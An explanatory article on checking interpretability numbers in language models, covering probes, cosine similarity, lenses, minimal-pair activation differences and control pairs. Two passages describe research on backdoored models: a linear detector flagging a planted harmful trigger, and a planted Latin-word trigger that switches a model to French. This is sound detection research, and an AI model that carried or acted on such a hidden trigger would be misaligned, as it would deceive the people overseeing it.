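# Checking an interpretability number: minimal-pair activation differences, nearest corpus examples and negative controls

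## What a single interpretability number measures and how it can mislead

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Researchers who want to know whether those lists encode the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement often summarize the answer in one figure, such as a classifier's 94% accuracy at recovering sentiment or a cosine similarity of 0.8 between two directions. These figures are easy to compute and compare across models, but researchers can't tell from a figure alone what produced it. The classifier could reach 94% because the model represents sentiment, or because one word in that set of reviews reveals the sentiment.

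### Basic terms

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. A token's position is its place in the sequence. If each word in "The film was great" is one token, "great" is at position 4. After each layer, the model has a vector at every position, called the activation, which is typically a list of thousands of numbers. In this example, "the activation at layer 12, position 4" means the vector at "great" after layer 12.

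Most current language models are transformers, an architecture in which each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as follows, leaving out the rescaling steps between layers:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

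Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, Attn_k is what layer k brings in from other positions, and MLP_k is what that layer adds by transforming each position separately. An activation is therefore a sum of many contributions (the word, its place in the sentence, the topic, the next word the model is about to output), and a statistic on the whole vector mixes them.

A direction is a vector considered without its length, like a compass bearing. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction: subtract the average activation for rude requests from the average for polite ones, and the result is a candidate direction for politeness. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is the cosine of the angle between them,

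cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

and runs from −1 to 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of exactly 1, because length plays no part.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations. For example, one might train it on the activations from 1,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, then score it on reviews not used in training. A lens is a fixed rule that turns an activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer. For the prompt "The capital of France is", it might rank "Paris" fortieth at a middle layer and first near the last layer.

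### Five common numbers

| Number | What goes into it | Usual reading of a good value |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two directions | Two vectors, for instance two differences of averages | The two features are related |
| Probe accuracy | Activations with labels; the share of unseen ones that the probe labels correctly | The model represents the label |
| Share of variance explained | Activations, and reconstructions of them from a limited set of parts | The parts are the model's own features |
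| Share judged interpretable | A description of each activation or feature, and a verdict on it from a person or another model | The activations have meanings that people can name |
| Rank of a token in a lens | One activation, one lens and one chosen token | The model is processing that concept at that layer |

The share of variance explained needs a formula. With x for an activation, x̂ for its reconstruction and x̄ for the average activation, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

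1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where E is the average over many activations. A value of 0 is no better than offering the average activation every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

It is hard to tell by eye whether any of these values is large. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is far from chance if random directions are the right comparison. Accuracy has a similar problem. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a preprint on arithmetic in language models, Merin (2026) probed for the last digit of the largest number in a maths question and got 40.8%. A classifier that always answers with the most common digit gets exactly the same score, even though 40.8% is about four times the accuracy of guessing uniformly among ten digits.

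### High numbers without the feature

In the simplest case, cosine similarity misleads because all activations share a large component. Suppose every activation in a layer has 10 units along one axis, whatever the text. An activation for a sentence about cooking might be (10, 1, 0) and one for a sentence about tax law (10, 0, 1). Their cosine is 100/101, about 0.99, although the parts that depend on the text are at right angles. Real models can come close to this. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traced the variability of similarity in the language models of its day to between one and five dimensions. In many cases, removing a single dimension completely changed which pairs of tokens were similar. Those dimensions did not drive the models' behaviour and seemed to handle minor features such as punctuation and position. The models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to any layer where a few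 coordinates are much larger than the rest.

A probe can score well by detecting a word that happens to correlate with the label. If every positive review in a data set calls its subject a "film" and every negative one a "movie", a probe can label all of them correctly from that word alone. Testing on unseen reviews does not expose the problem if they follow the same pattern. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a subtler case, found by Levinstein and Herrmann, in which probes meant to separate true statements from false ones did poorly on negated statements, even after training on the positive versions of those statements and on other negated ones. The probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not elsewhere.

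A flexible probe may compute a property itself instead of reading it from the model. Suppose a text contains two digits and the probe has to classify whether their sum is even. If the activation records only whether each digit is odd, say as two separate coordinates, no linear probe can get all four cases right. A small neural network can, and would score 100%, but the model might not represent the parity of the sum anywhere. Barez and colleagues point out that a complex probe can score highly either because the model encodes the property in a complicated form or because the probe works it out from other features, and they recommend the simplest probe that will do. A linear probe's score can also mislead, because with 300 examples and 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can in general fit any labelling of its training set, including a random one, so only accuracy on unseen examples is informative.

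A search over many layers is likely to turn up a correlation by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, demonstrates this with BERT, an early transformer. The network had random weights, so it had learned nothing. The analysis ran 300 film-review sentences through it, correlated the sentiment label with each main axis of variation at each layer, and counted every correlation with p below 0.05 as a finding. Some correlations met that threshold. When there is no real correlation, a test still has a 5% chance of meeting it, so a search over 20 independent combinations of layer and axis has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The demonstration deliberately left out any correction for the number of comparisons, and according to the paper, an ordinary correction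 would probably remove these hits. The same problem affects any study that probes 32 layers and reports the best result.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the share of variance explained on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated activations of 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few parts from a large dictionary. All four explained about 71% of the variance, even though three had recovered between 7% and 9% of the true features and the fourth 43%. The recovered features were almost all common ones, because a rarely active feature contributes little to the reconstruction error, and an autoencoder can miss thousands of such features without increasing it much.

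Their test on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, casts similar doubt on interpretability scores. Sparse autoencoders with some components frozen at random values scored 0.87 on an automated measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A researcher who saw only the 0.87 would probably have judged the partly random autoencoders a success.

Token ranks can also mislead because a lens that works token by token can show only a fragment of a longer word. In an example from Barez and colleagues, "photoperiodism" may split into several tokens, and if "photo" ranks first, readers can't tell whether the activation concerns photoperiodism or photographs.

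### Low numbers that hide a feature

Two activations can also share a feature and still have a low cosine, the reverse of the cooking and tax example. If the first axis represents the shared feature and each activation also has a large component of its own, as in (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10), the cosine is only 1/101, about 0.01, even though the shared feature is equally strong in both.

A linear probe can miss information that an activation contains. It draws a flat boundary, and *DirectProbe* (2021) warns that this may mischaracterise representations whose classes need a curved one. A linear probe can also fail when a flat boundary is enough. Merin tested whether the activation at the last token of a maths prompt still holds a digit from earlier in the question. An ordinary linear probe, tested on unfamiliar kinds of question, was right only 12% to 27% of the time, against 10% for guessing.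 When prompts differed only in that digit, and the analysis removed everything they had in common, the same type of probe averaged 79% to 88% in three models and reached 92% to 97% in a fourth. The activation did hold the digit, but the digit's effect on it was small compared with the differences between questions.

Lenses also produce false negatives. Some language models accept images as well as text, with one activation for each image patch. *LatentLens* (2026) describes these activations using the text examples with the nearest activations, and compares the results with the logit lens. For a patch showing a church tower, the logit lens gave some sensible tokens at a late layer, while the nearest examples were accurate at every layer, with phrases such as "large tower with clocks". Elsewhere the logit lens often returned punctuation, word fragments or unrelated Chinese tokens. Using the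 logit lens alone would therefore have underestimated the share of interpretable patches. These are chosen examples, so they show that the gap exists but not how large it usually is.

### Presence, readability and use

Much of the confusion comes from conflating three claims about information in a model. Information is present if the activation contains it, readable if a given method can extract it, and used if the model's output depends on it. Readability depends on the method, so "the digit is readable" is incomplete without the probe used and the amount of data it was trained on.

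Researchers have not always distinguished them. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that researchers take good probe performance as a sign of several things, including the quality of a representation and the readability of its information, and take poor performance as a sign that the property is absent. The inference to absence is less reliable. *Representation in large language models* defends a careful version of it, that the failure of every attempted probe is strong though defeasible evidence that the information is missing. Merin's digit shows how easily that evidence can be defeated. A second decoder, the best Merin could build for reading one prompt at a time, did no better than the ordinary probe, even though the digit was demonstrably there.

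Being able to read information from a model's activations also does not show that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that a probe's accuracy is a proxy for how accessible information is, not a measure of its causal use. Models incidentally learn properties that their task does not require. When Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) probed for such properties in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, the probes scored considerably above chance, even for a property that was random noise in the data.

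Merin found an example in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, using prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model never writes the name of the country. From layer 12 on, a simple readout at the last token of the prompt identified the country 92% to 100% of the time. To test whether the model used this information, Merin replaced the activation with the one from a prompt about a city in another country. Replacing it at the last token did not change the answer in any layer through layer 20. Replacing it at the last token of the city's name, in layers 4 to 12, changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. So the model did use the country, but at the city's name rather than at the last token of the prompt, where the readout was nearly perfect.

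Replacement of this kind is activation patching. The other common test of use is erasure, which deletes the component of an activation h along a probe's direction w,

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w,

and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. A clear change is evidence of use, provided the erasure did not damage other information along the way. No change is weaker evidence of non-use, as Barez and colleagues caution, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same answer by another route.

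Sometimes it is enough to show that information can be read from a model, without showing that the model uses it. The survey describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a planted harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger. A linear detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, on a scale where chance is 50%. That was enough to raise an alarm, but not to explain how the trigger works.

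### The question behind each check

Comparing activations on a minimal pair, two prompts that are alike except for one chosen feature, tests whether that feature alone changes the activation at a given layer and position. Retrieving the nearest examples from a corpus shows which other texts produce similar activations, without a list of labels fixed in advance. The remaining three checks are negative controls in a loose sense, because each tests whether something less interesting than the claimed feature could explain the number. Subtracting the mean shows how much of a similarity remains without the part common to all activations. Shuffling the labels is a negative control in the strict sense, a run of the same analysis where the claimed effect should be absent, and it shows how high the whole procedure can score when the labels carry no information. Trying a simpler lens shows whether an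 elaborate one recovers anything from an activation that the simpler one does not.

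## Subtracting the activations of two prompts that differ in one feature

"The film was great" and "The film was terrible" form a minimal pair for sentiment. Subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's removes whatever the two prompts contribute equally, and researchers hope the remainder is the model's representation of sentiment.

Early minimal-pair studies of language models examined only outputs. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), Marvin and Linzen introduced the approach in 2018 to test grammar. For example, a model passes if it gives "The dog barks" a higher probability than "The dog bark". BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 English pairs, followed in 2020, and researchers later reused its sentences to study activations.

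### From two prompts to a mean difference

The first step is to write the pairs. For grammar, *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) requires the ungrammatical string to be a single error away from a grammatical way of expressing the same message. "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerge" do not qualify, because several errors separate them. "The film was great" and "I hated that film" are also a bad pair, because the subject, the verb and the position of "film" change along with the sentiment. A good set has many pairs, with varied topics and edited words (great/terrible, superb/dreadful, charming/tedious).

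The next step is to align the token positions. "Great" may be one token and "lacklustre" three, which would shift every later word by two positions. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) requires each word in its paired five-word sentence openings to start at the same token offset, and the tokens after the subject to be identical. Equal total length is not enough, because words can still start at different positions in two 12-token prompts.

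Changing some features also changes the length of a sentence. The passive "The book was taken by her" has two more words than "She took the book", so matching words by position would compare "the" with "was", the third word of each sentence. Matching "took" with "taken" would capture the change in that word but not in the sentence's structure. Patel, Choshen and Abend (2022), in *On Neurons Invariant to Sentence Structural Changes in Neural Machine Translation*, avoided this alignment problem in an English-German translation model by averaging the activations over each sentence, but this mixes every word into the result.

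Most language models process text from left to right, so an activation depends only on the tokens up to its position. The two prompts' activations should therefore be identical before the edit, apart from rounding error, and confirming this is a simple check on the alignment. At the edited word, the difference in activations includes the difference between the two words' starting vectors. At a later token that both prompts share, such as the full stop, the starting vectors are the same, so the whole difference comes from information the layers have moved from earlier positions.

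The researcher also has to choose a layer. Early layers tend to reflect the wording of a prompt more than its meaning. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or images under two different instructions. They then fitted rules that turn the activations under the first instruction into those under the second. The simplest rule adds the mean difference. In Llama-3-8B, rules fitted on a reworded version of the second instruction still predicted the activations under the original wording, except at the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, which also accepts images, this worked mainly in the deeper layers. A researcher who picks the layer with the best result needs fresh pairs to measure that result.

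After that, the arithmetic is short. For pair i, the difference vector is

d_i = a_i⁺ − a_i⁻,

where a_i⁺ and a_i⁻ are the activations of the two members at the same layer and matching position. The mean difference over n pairs is

d̄ = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n) / n.

The activation difference, averaged over all prompt pairs, equals the average activation of the positive prompts minus the average activation of the negative ones, so it is also called the difference-in-means.

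The last step is a test on pairs that played no part in computing d̄. For a new pair with difference vector d, the score is

s = (d · d̄) / ‖d̄‖,

the distance the edit moves the activation along the mean difference. If the direction captures sentiment, s should be positive for nearly all new pairs. If it captures nothing, about half will be positive, and randomly flipping the signs of the pairs shows how far the share can stray from half by chance. The new pairs should also use new edited words, since a direction that only separates "great" from "terrible" will pass any test made of those two words. New topics help too. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted their rules on short emotional stories and applied them to passages in various writing styles. In the deeper layers of Llama-3-8B, adding the mean difference explained markedly less of the change than it had within a single data set.

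### What cancels and what averages out

A small example shows why the subtraction works. Suppose that the activations in pair i are

a_i⁺ = t_i + 0.6c + w_i⁺

a_i⁻ = t_i − 0.6c + w_i⁻

Here t_i is the contribution of the topic and everything else the prompts share, c is a concept direction of length 1, and w_i⁺ and w_i⁻ are specific to the edited words. Subtracting gives

d_i = 1.2c + (w_i⁺ − w_i⁻).

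Subtraction removes the topic vector t_i completely, even if it is 50 times as long as c, but leaves the difference between the words. Suppose this word difference has length 3 and is at right angles to c, which has length 1.2. The full difference vector then has length √(1.2² + 3²), about 3.23, and its cosine with c is only 0.37.

Averaging reduces the word part if the edited words vary. When n vectors point in unrelated directions, the length of their sum grows as √n, so the length of their average shrinks as 1/√n. With 25 pairs, the word part falls from 3 to 0.6, and the cosine of the mean difference with c rises to 0.89. With 100 pairs, the word part is 0.3 and the cosine is 0.97.

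The cosine depends on the number of different edits, not the number of pairs. If all 100 pairs swap "great" for "terrible", the word part stays at 3 and the cosine at 0.37. If they reuse ten word pairs ten times each, the word part falls only to about 0.95 and the cosine reaches 0.78, the same as for ten pairs that each use a different swap.

In this example, two individual difference vectors have an average cosine of only 1.44/10.44, or 0.14, even though each contains the concept at full strength, because the word parts dominate. Two mean differences, each from 100 separate pairs, have a cosine of about 0.94. A low cosine between two individual difference vectors is therefore weak evidence against a shared feature. Splitting the pairs in half and comparing the two mean differences is a much better test.

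Given enough samples, unpaired prompts would give the same answer, but they are noisier. If the topic part has length 10 and the researcher compares 100 positive prompts with 100 negative prompts on unrelated topics, the leftover topic part has a length of about 10 × √(2/100), or 1.4, which is longer than the 1.2 from the concept. Pairing removes the topic part from each difference, so minimal pairs can also reveal features that an ordinary probe misses.

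### What does not cancel

Averaging removes only what varies from pair to pair. Suppose the negative prompt is always the less expected of the two, and this adds the same vector s to every difference, with length 1.6 and at right angles to c. As the number of pairs grows, the mean difference approaches 1.2c + s, which has length 2 and a cosine of 0.6 with c. Adding more pairs would not raise the cosine above 0.6.

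The edited word is the most obvious source of such a component. Many features can be expressed with only a few words. Pairs that test reflexive pronouns, for instance, reuse "herself", "himself" and "itself", so a large part of the average difference comes from those words rather than the feature.

Length and tokenisation also matter, because models encode the position of each token. Patel and colleagues ran 1,169 pairs of active and passive sentences through a small translation model and correlated the value of each neuron, a single coordinate of the activation, across the two versions. Word choice and sentence length accounted for most of the strong correlations they found, so the correlations don't show that the neurons respond to meaning and ignore structure. Much of the pattern remained when they replaced each sentence's words with random ones and kept its length the same, and they reproduced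 another part of it by keeping the words and removing the information about position. Random pairs of sentences that shared only their structure, such as two active sentences, gave correlations between −0.17 and 0.20. The model predates the current generation, but today's models also receive word identity and position as inputs, so the same check applies to them.

A third leftover difference is how surprising the text is. This is measured as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token. In base 2, a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Ungrammatical sentences usually contain a less expected token than their grammatical partners, and so do many false statements compared with true ones. For example, "Lyon" is a less likely ending than "Paris" for "The capital of France is". A difference vector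 from such pairs could represent grammar or truth, or only surprisal.

The last problem is that the example adds the concept and the topic together, but in a real model they can interact. "Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller and a complaint about a car's brakes. The same edit then moves the activation in different directions in different contexts, and the mean difference may not fit either one. Checking the spread of s across topics, as well as the mean, reveals this.

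### Control pairs

A control pair is two prompts that differ by a similar edit which leaves the chosen feature unchanged. It measures how much of a difference the edit would produce anyway. For the pair "The film was great" and "The film was terrible", suitable controls depend on which leftover is under suspicion:

| Possible explanation of the difference | Control pair |
|---|---|
| Any change of word | "The film was great" / "The film was superb" |
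| Length and token positions | "The film was great" / "The new film was great" |
| Surprise | "The film was great" / "The film was resplendent" |
| Word order, measured at "actor" | "The actor praised the director" / "The director praised the actor" |

In the algebraic example, the activation difference has length 3 for a control pair that swaps one positive word for another and 3.23 for a pair that changes the sentiment, which is only 8% longer. The squared lengths are more informative because their averages, 9 for the control and 10.44 for the sentiment change, differ by 1.44, the square of the concept's true contribution of 1.2.

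Direction is usually a better test than length, so the researcher also computes s for the control pairs. If swapping "great" for "superb" moves the activation as far along the mean difference as swapping "great" for "terrible", then d̄ is not a sentiment direction. A sentiment pair has a natural order, positive minus negative, but "great" and "superb" do not. Averaging control differences in an arbitrary order can make them cancel and hide the effect of the swap, so for such pairs it is safer to compare the absolute value of s. Controls for surprise do have an order, from expected to unexpected, so the researcher can average their differences and subtract the result from d̄.

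In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied homonyms such as "bank", which can mean a riverbank or a financial institution. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the activations of the same word in two contexts. A large distance might reflect the two meanings, but the word's position and grammatical role also differ between the sentences. As a control, they compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", where its position and role change but its meaning stays the same.

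| Layers of Llama-3.2-3B | Homonyms, median distance | Reordered sentences, median distance |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.483 | 0.113 |
| Middle | 0.546 | 0.223 |
| Late | 0.482 | 0.190 |

The homonym distance was larger at each of the 28 layers, so position and role alone do not explain it. In the middle layers, though, moving a word whose meaning stays fixed produces a distance about 40% as large.

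Even with this control, some of the distance may come from the surrounding words rather than the meaning of "bank". Reordering keeps all the words of a sentence, whereas many of the homonym sentences have almost no words in common, as in "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". Comparing two unrelated sentences that both use "bank" for a riverbank would test this. Scott and colleagues ran the control on only one of their three models, and used raw cosines without correcting for the component that all activations share.

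The position of the edit also matters. Their list includes "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", which are identical up to and including "pen". In a left-to-right model, the activations at that word are therefore identical, and the distance between them is 0 regardless of how the model represents the two meanings. Such pairs lower the homonym figures, so they don't weaken the comparison with the control, but they can't measure ambiguity at that word.

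*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), the second study, used a scrambled trigger as its control. It examined Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor: a trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) makes it switch from English to French. Comparing prompts with and without the trigger would mix the effect of adding nine odd tokens with the effect of recognising the trigger, so the control appended the same tokens in random order. The model favoured French on 98% of prompts with the intact trigger and 12% with the scrambled one. A French-English probe showed the same contrast inside the model. For the scrambled text, the probe's probability of French was about 0.5 at layer 0, presumably because of the tokens themselves, but less than 0.1 by layer 4.

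The choice of scramble made a large difference. When Kulumba and colleagues reordered the three words but kept the tokens inside each word in place, the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five new orders. In the fifth, a complete reversal, it worked about 70% of the time. Reordering the words would have been a misleading control, because most of those prompts still contain a working trigger. Checking the model's output is a simple way to confirm that a control edit removed or preserved the feature as intended.

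### Difference vectors in 104 models

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, compared difference vectors from 150,000 minimal pairs, 1,000 for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in English, 38 in Chinese and 45 in Russian. One phenomenon is the agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its noun, as in "Anne hasn't respected herself" against "Anne hasn't respected itself". They ran the sentences through 104 open-weight models and recorded the activations of the third-from-last token at five evenly spaced layers. For each pair, they subtracted the activation of the ungrammatical sentence from that of the grammatical one. They call the cosine between two of these difference vectors linguistic similarity.

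To test whether models agree, they took a random tenth of the pairs in each language. For each pair, they listed the 1% of the pool with the most similar difference vectors in one model, did the same in another model, and calculated the share of entries common to both lists. Two random lists would share about 1% of their entries.

| Language | Average overlap between two models | Random lists | Both models group pairs by phenomenon only |
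|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.471 | 0.01 | about 0.68 |
| Chinese | 0.414 | 0.01 | about 0.38 |
| Russian | 0.139 | 0.01 | about 0.45 |

The figures in the last column follow from the set-up used by Zhou and colleagues, who do not give them. The English pool has 6,700 pairs, about 100 for each phenomenon, and each list has 67 entries. If both models fill their lists with randomly chosen pairs from the right phenomenon, the lists will still share about two thirds of their entries. The Chinese and Russian lists have only 38 and 45 entries, so random choice gives less overlap.

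An overlap of 0.471 is 47 times the random level, but models could reach it by agreeing only on which pairs belong to the same phenomenon. English may also score higher than Chinese partly because its lists are longer. The low Russian figure is harder to dismiss, because it is less than a third of what grouping by phenomenon would produce. Zhou and colleagues attribute the differences to training data. The Chinese results support this explanation, since bilingual and multilingual models formed one cluster and models trained mainly on English formed another. The averages also include many closely related models, such as the base and chat versions of one model, which tend to agree with each other.

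They then compared the similarities with linguists' categories. At the finest level, difference vectors from the same phenomenon were much more similar than vectors from different phenomena. The gap roughly halved at the next level, which groups phenomena under terms such as "binding", and halved again for broad fields such as syntax and semantics. The researchers suggest that the broad categories are more interconnected than linguists have recognised.

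Shared edited words are a simpler explanation for the similarity. In all four examples of high similarity that the paper prints, the two pairs contain the same edit. Two English pairs change "her" to "herself", two more change "herself" to "itself", and the Chinese pairs all add the same question particle. Pairs within one phenomenon often share their edited words and pairs from different fields seldom do, so shared words alone would make similarity match fine categories well and broad ones poorly. The paper singles out one exception, the high similarity between one type of binding, classed under syntax and semantics, and anaphor agreement, classed under morphology. Shared words would explain this too, since both involve reflexive pronouns. A control would compare pairs from the same phenomenon that share no edited words.

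Their other results also suggest that subtraction does not completely remove the topic, because difference vectors were slightly more similar when the sentences themselves had similar meanings. They acknowledge that the pairs in existing data sets may differ in more than the intended phenomenon.

### A shared component of ungrammaticality

Each of the 150,000 difference vectors is the activation for a grammatical sentence minus the activation for an ungrammatical one. If models have a general signal for "something is wrong here", or for surprise, every difference vector will contain it, and two unrelated phenomena can look alike. For example, if each phenomenon's vector combines a shared part of length 1.6 with its own part of length 1.2, and all these parts are at right angles to each other, then each vector has length 2 and the cosine between them is 2.56/4, or 0.64.

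There is some evidence for such a signal. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), every model gave grammatical sentences a higher average probability than their ungrammatical partners. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained one linear probe on ordinary English sentences and artificially damaged versions of them. The probe also judged grammaticality in other languages better than the models' own probabilities did. This suggests a common direction that reflects more than how improbable a sentence is.

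The results of Zhou and colleagues limit how large a shared component of the difference vectors can be, at least across languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine between English and Chinese difference vectors was at most 0.049. A dominant shared signal would have produced much higher cosines, but a probe can work with a small component as long as its sign is consistent, so low cosines are compatible with a successful probe. The cosines are so small that finer comparisons between them are doubtful. Each of three English categories was most similar to its Chinese counterpart, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that the model captures the relationship. But for polarity items, words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context, the similarity was 0.01783 with the Chinese counterpart and 0.01780 with an unrelated Chinese category.

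Within one language, a component shared by all the difference vectors could still account for part of the agreement between models. If it were equally strong in every vector, it would raise all the cosines and leave the lists of nearest pairs mostly unchanged. Its strength probably varies, though, because some errors are worse than others. Pairs with glaring errors would then appear on each other's lists, and two models' lists would match simply because the component is strong for the same pairs in both.

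Subtracting the mean difference of all phenomena before computing the cosines would remove the constant part of the signal. To control for the varying part, researchers could adapt an experiment from *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, which trains a probe on ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth of a set and grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth. A probe that only detects probability should then fail on new sentences. The equivalent here would be minimal pairs in which the ungrammatical sentence is more probable. If difference vectors from those pairs still resemble the ordinary ones, surprise does not explain the resemblance.

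### The size of a difference

A long difference vector looks like strong evidence that the model responds to a feature. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's measurements show why it is not. For six models and six data sets, they computed how far a change of instruction moves the activations for the same texts or images, as a fraction of their original size:

‖X_B − X_A‖² / ‖X_A‖²,

where X_A and X_B contain the activations under the two instructions. The largest changes came from switching between an irrelevant question and a relevant one, for instance from "What is the capital of France?" to "What emotion does this text express?". The smallest came from switching between two specific questions about the same attribute, such as "Does this text express joy?" and "Does this text express sadness?".

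The second comparison is close to a minimal pair and isolates one meaningful contrast, while the first changes the subject, the wording and the kind of answer required. The size of the difference reflects how much the prompts differ overall, so carelessly matched pairs tend to score higher. The measure also grew from between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers to between 0.1 and 1 near the output, so a raw comparison across layers will nearly always show larger differences in the late ones. Comparing each difference with control pairs at the same layer avoids this problem.

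A large difference can also carry less of the relevant information. Cheng and Kriegeskorte added the mean difference to LLaVA-OneVision's activations to make it count the people in a picture when it had been instructed to do something else. When asked whether there were any people, the model often gave the right number, such as five for one picture and four for another. When asked about the capital of France, it changed its answer from "Paris" to "two", whether the picture contained two people, five or none. Here the mean difference made the model answer with a number but didn't supply the count. These few published examples don't establish a success rate, but they fit the algebra, since averaging over pictures keeps what the instruction changes in every case and removes what depends on the individual picture.

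## What minimal pairs reveal that an ordinary probe misses

Merin's preprint on arithmetic details a case in which a linear probe could barely read a digit and minimal pairs exposed the probe's failure. It also covers the opposite error, in which a probe succeeds and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model has computed something.

### Ten prompts that differ in one digit

The questions come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each prompt contains four solved problems, the test question and "Answer:", and the activation comes from the prompt's last token. Merin made 137 families of ten prompts from 77 questions. The prompts in a family match token for token except for the last digit of one number, which runs from 0 to 9, so any two are a minimal pair. Two of the four models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, are standard transformers. The other two, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B,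 are looped, meaning they run the same block of layers several times.

Two probes then try to identify the digit. Both are the same linear classifier, tested on questions that were not in its training set, and they differ only in their input. The ordinary probe receives the activation h_ij for question i with digit j. The minimal-pair probe receives

h_ij − h̄_i,

where h̄_i is the average over the ten prompts of the family. As with a single pair, the subtraction removes what the question contributes. The average is the same for all ten prompts, so subtracting it doesn't give the digit away.

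With these questions, the ordinary probe scored at most 27% and the minimal-pair probe averaged at least 79%. Since 77 questions are not many, the ordinary probe might simply have needed more data, so Merin trained it on thousands of different questions, with one prompt for each:

| Model | Training questions | Best probe on single prompts | Minimal-pair probe, same test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5,249 | 19% | 91% |
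| Ouro-1.4B | 5,249 | 36% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45,249 | 52% | 86% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 45,249 | 31% | 79% |

The 52% is for the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. At the earlier layers tested, the best probe scored 23% to 29%. More training data still helped a little on some questions, so a much larger training set might narrow the gap further.

The two probes' scores aren't directly comparable, because the minimal-pair probe also uses the other variants of the test question. It shows that information about the digit is present in the activations, but it can't identify the digit in a new prompt. Its presence alone is weak evidence, since changing an input token nearly always changes later activations slightly. The probe also works on questions it wasn't trained on, which is more informative because it means the digit changes the activations in a similar way whatever the question. The probe doesn't need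 all ten variants to detect this change, and still scored 65% to 90% when Merin subtracted a single variant instead of the family average.

### Why the ordinary probe fails

The digit is present, and a linear probe is expressive enough to find it once the question's effect on the activations is removed. The ordinary probe's low accuracy therefore doesn't fit either of the usual explanations in the survey by Barez and colleagues, that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. A more flexible probe didn't help. In the two smaller models, a small neural network working from single prompts never got above 24% accuracy.

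The digit has only a small effect. In Ouro-1.4B, the ten variants of a question differ by only 5% to 7% as much as different questions do. This is hard for a probe to detect because questions vary 6.5 to 12 times as much along the digit's directions as along an average one. Along the digit's directions, the variance from the digit is 0.5% to 2.3% of the variance from the questions. At 1%, the standard deviation from the questions is ten times that from the digit.

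Directions fitted to shuffled digit labels were about as busy as these, so these directions are not unusually busy for a change of this kind. The ordinary probe can read a larger change more easily. When Merin replaced the digit with one of ten random words in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe identified the word 24% to 74% of the time. The size of the change may not be the whole explanation in every model, because in Ouro-2.6B the random words also fell along less busy directions.

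A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent, which matters for claims about when a model works out its answer. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", which the models solved in written steps. They probed for A and B at every layer and position, and treated accuracy above 90% as a sign that the model had derived the value. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best accuracy before the written steps was 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A. During the steps, it was at least 97% for both. They concluded that the model computes these values while it writes.

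Merin repeated the experiment and also probed for the first number in B's equation (the 2 in "B = 2 + 3"), which the model did not have to compute because it is written in the prompt. At the last token of the prompt, the ordinary probe identified this number 59% of the time and the minimal-pair probe 100%, so the 90% rule would wrongly count it as missing there. The rule fails only at that position, since the ordinary probe scored 94% to 100% for the same number at earlier ones. Kudo and colleagues also based their conclusion on interventions, and it may well be right, but low probe accuracy is poor evidence for it.

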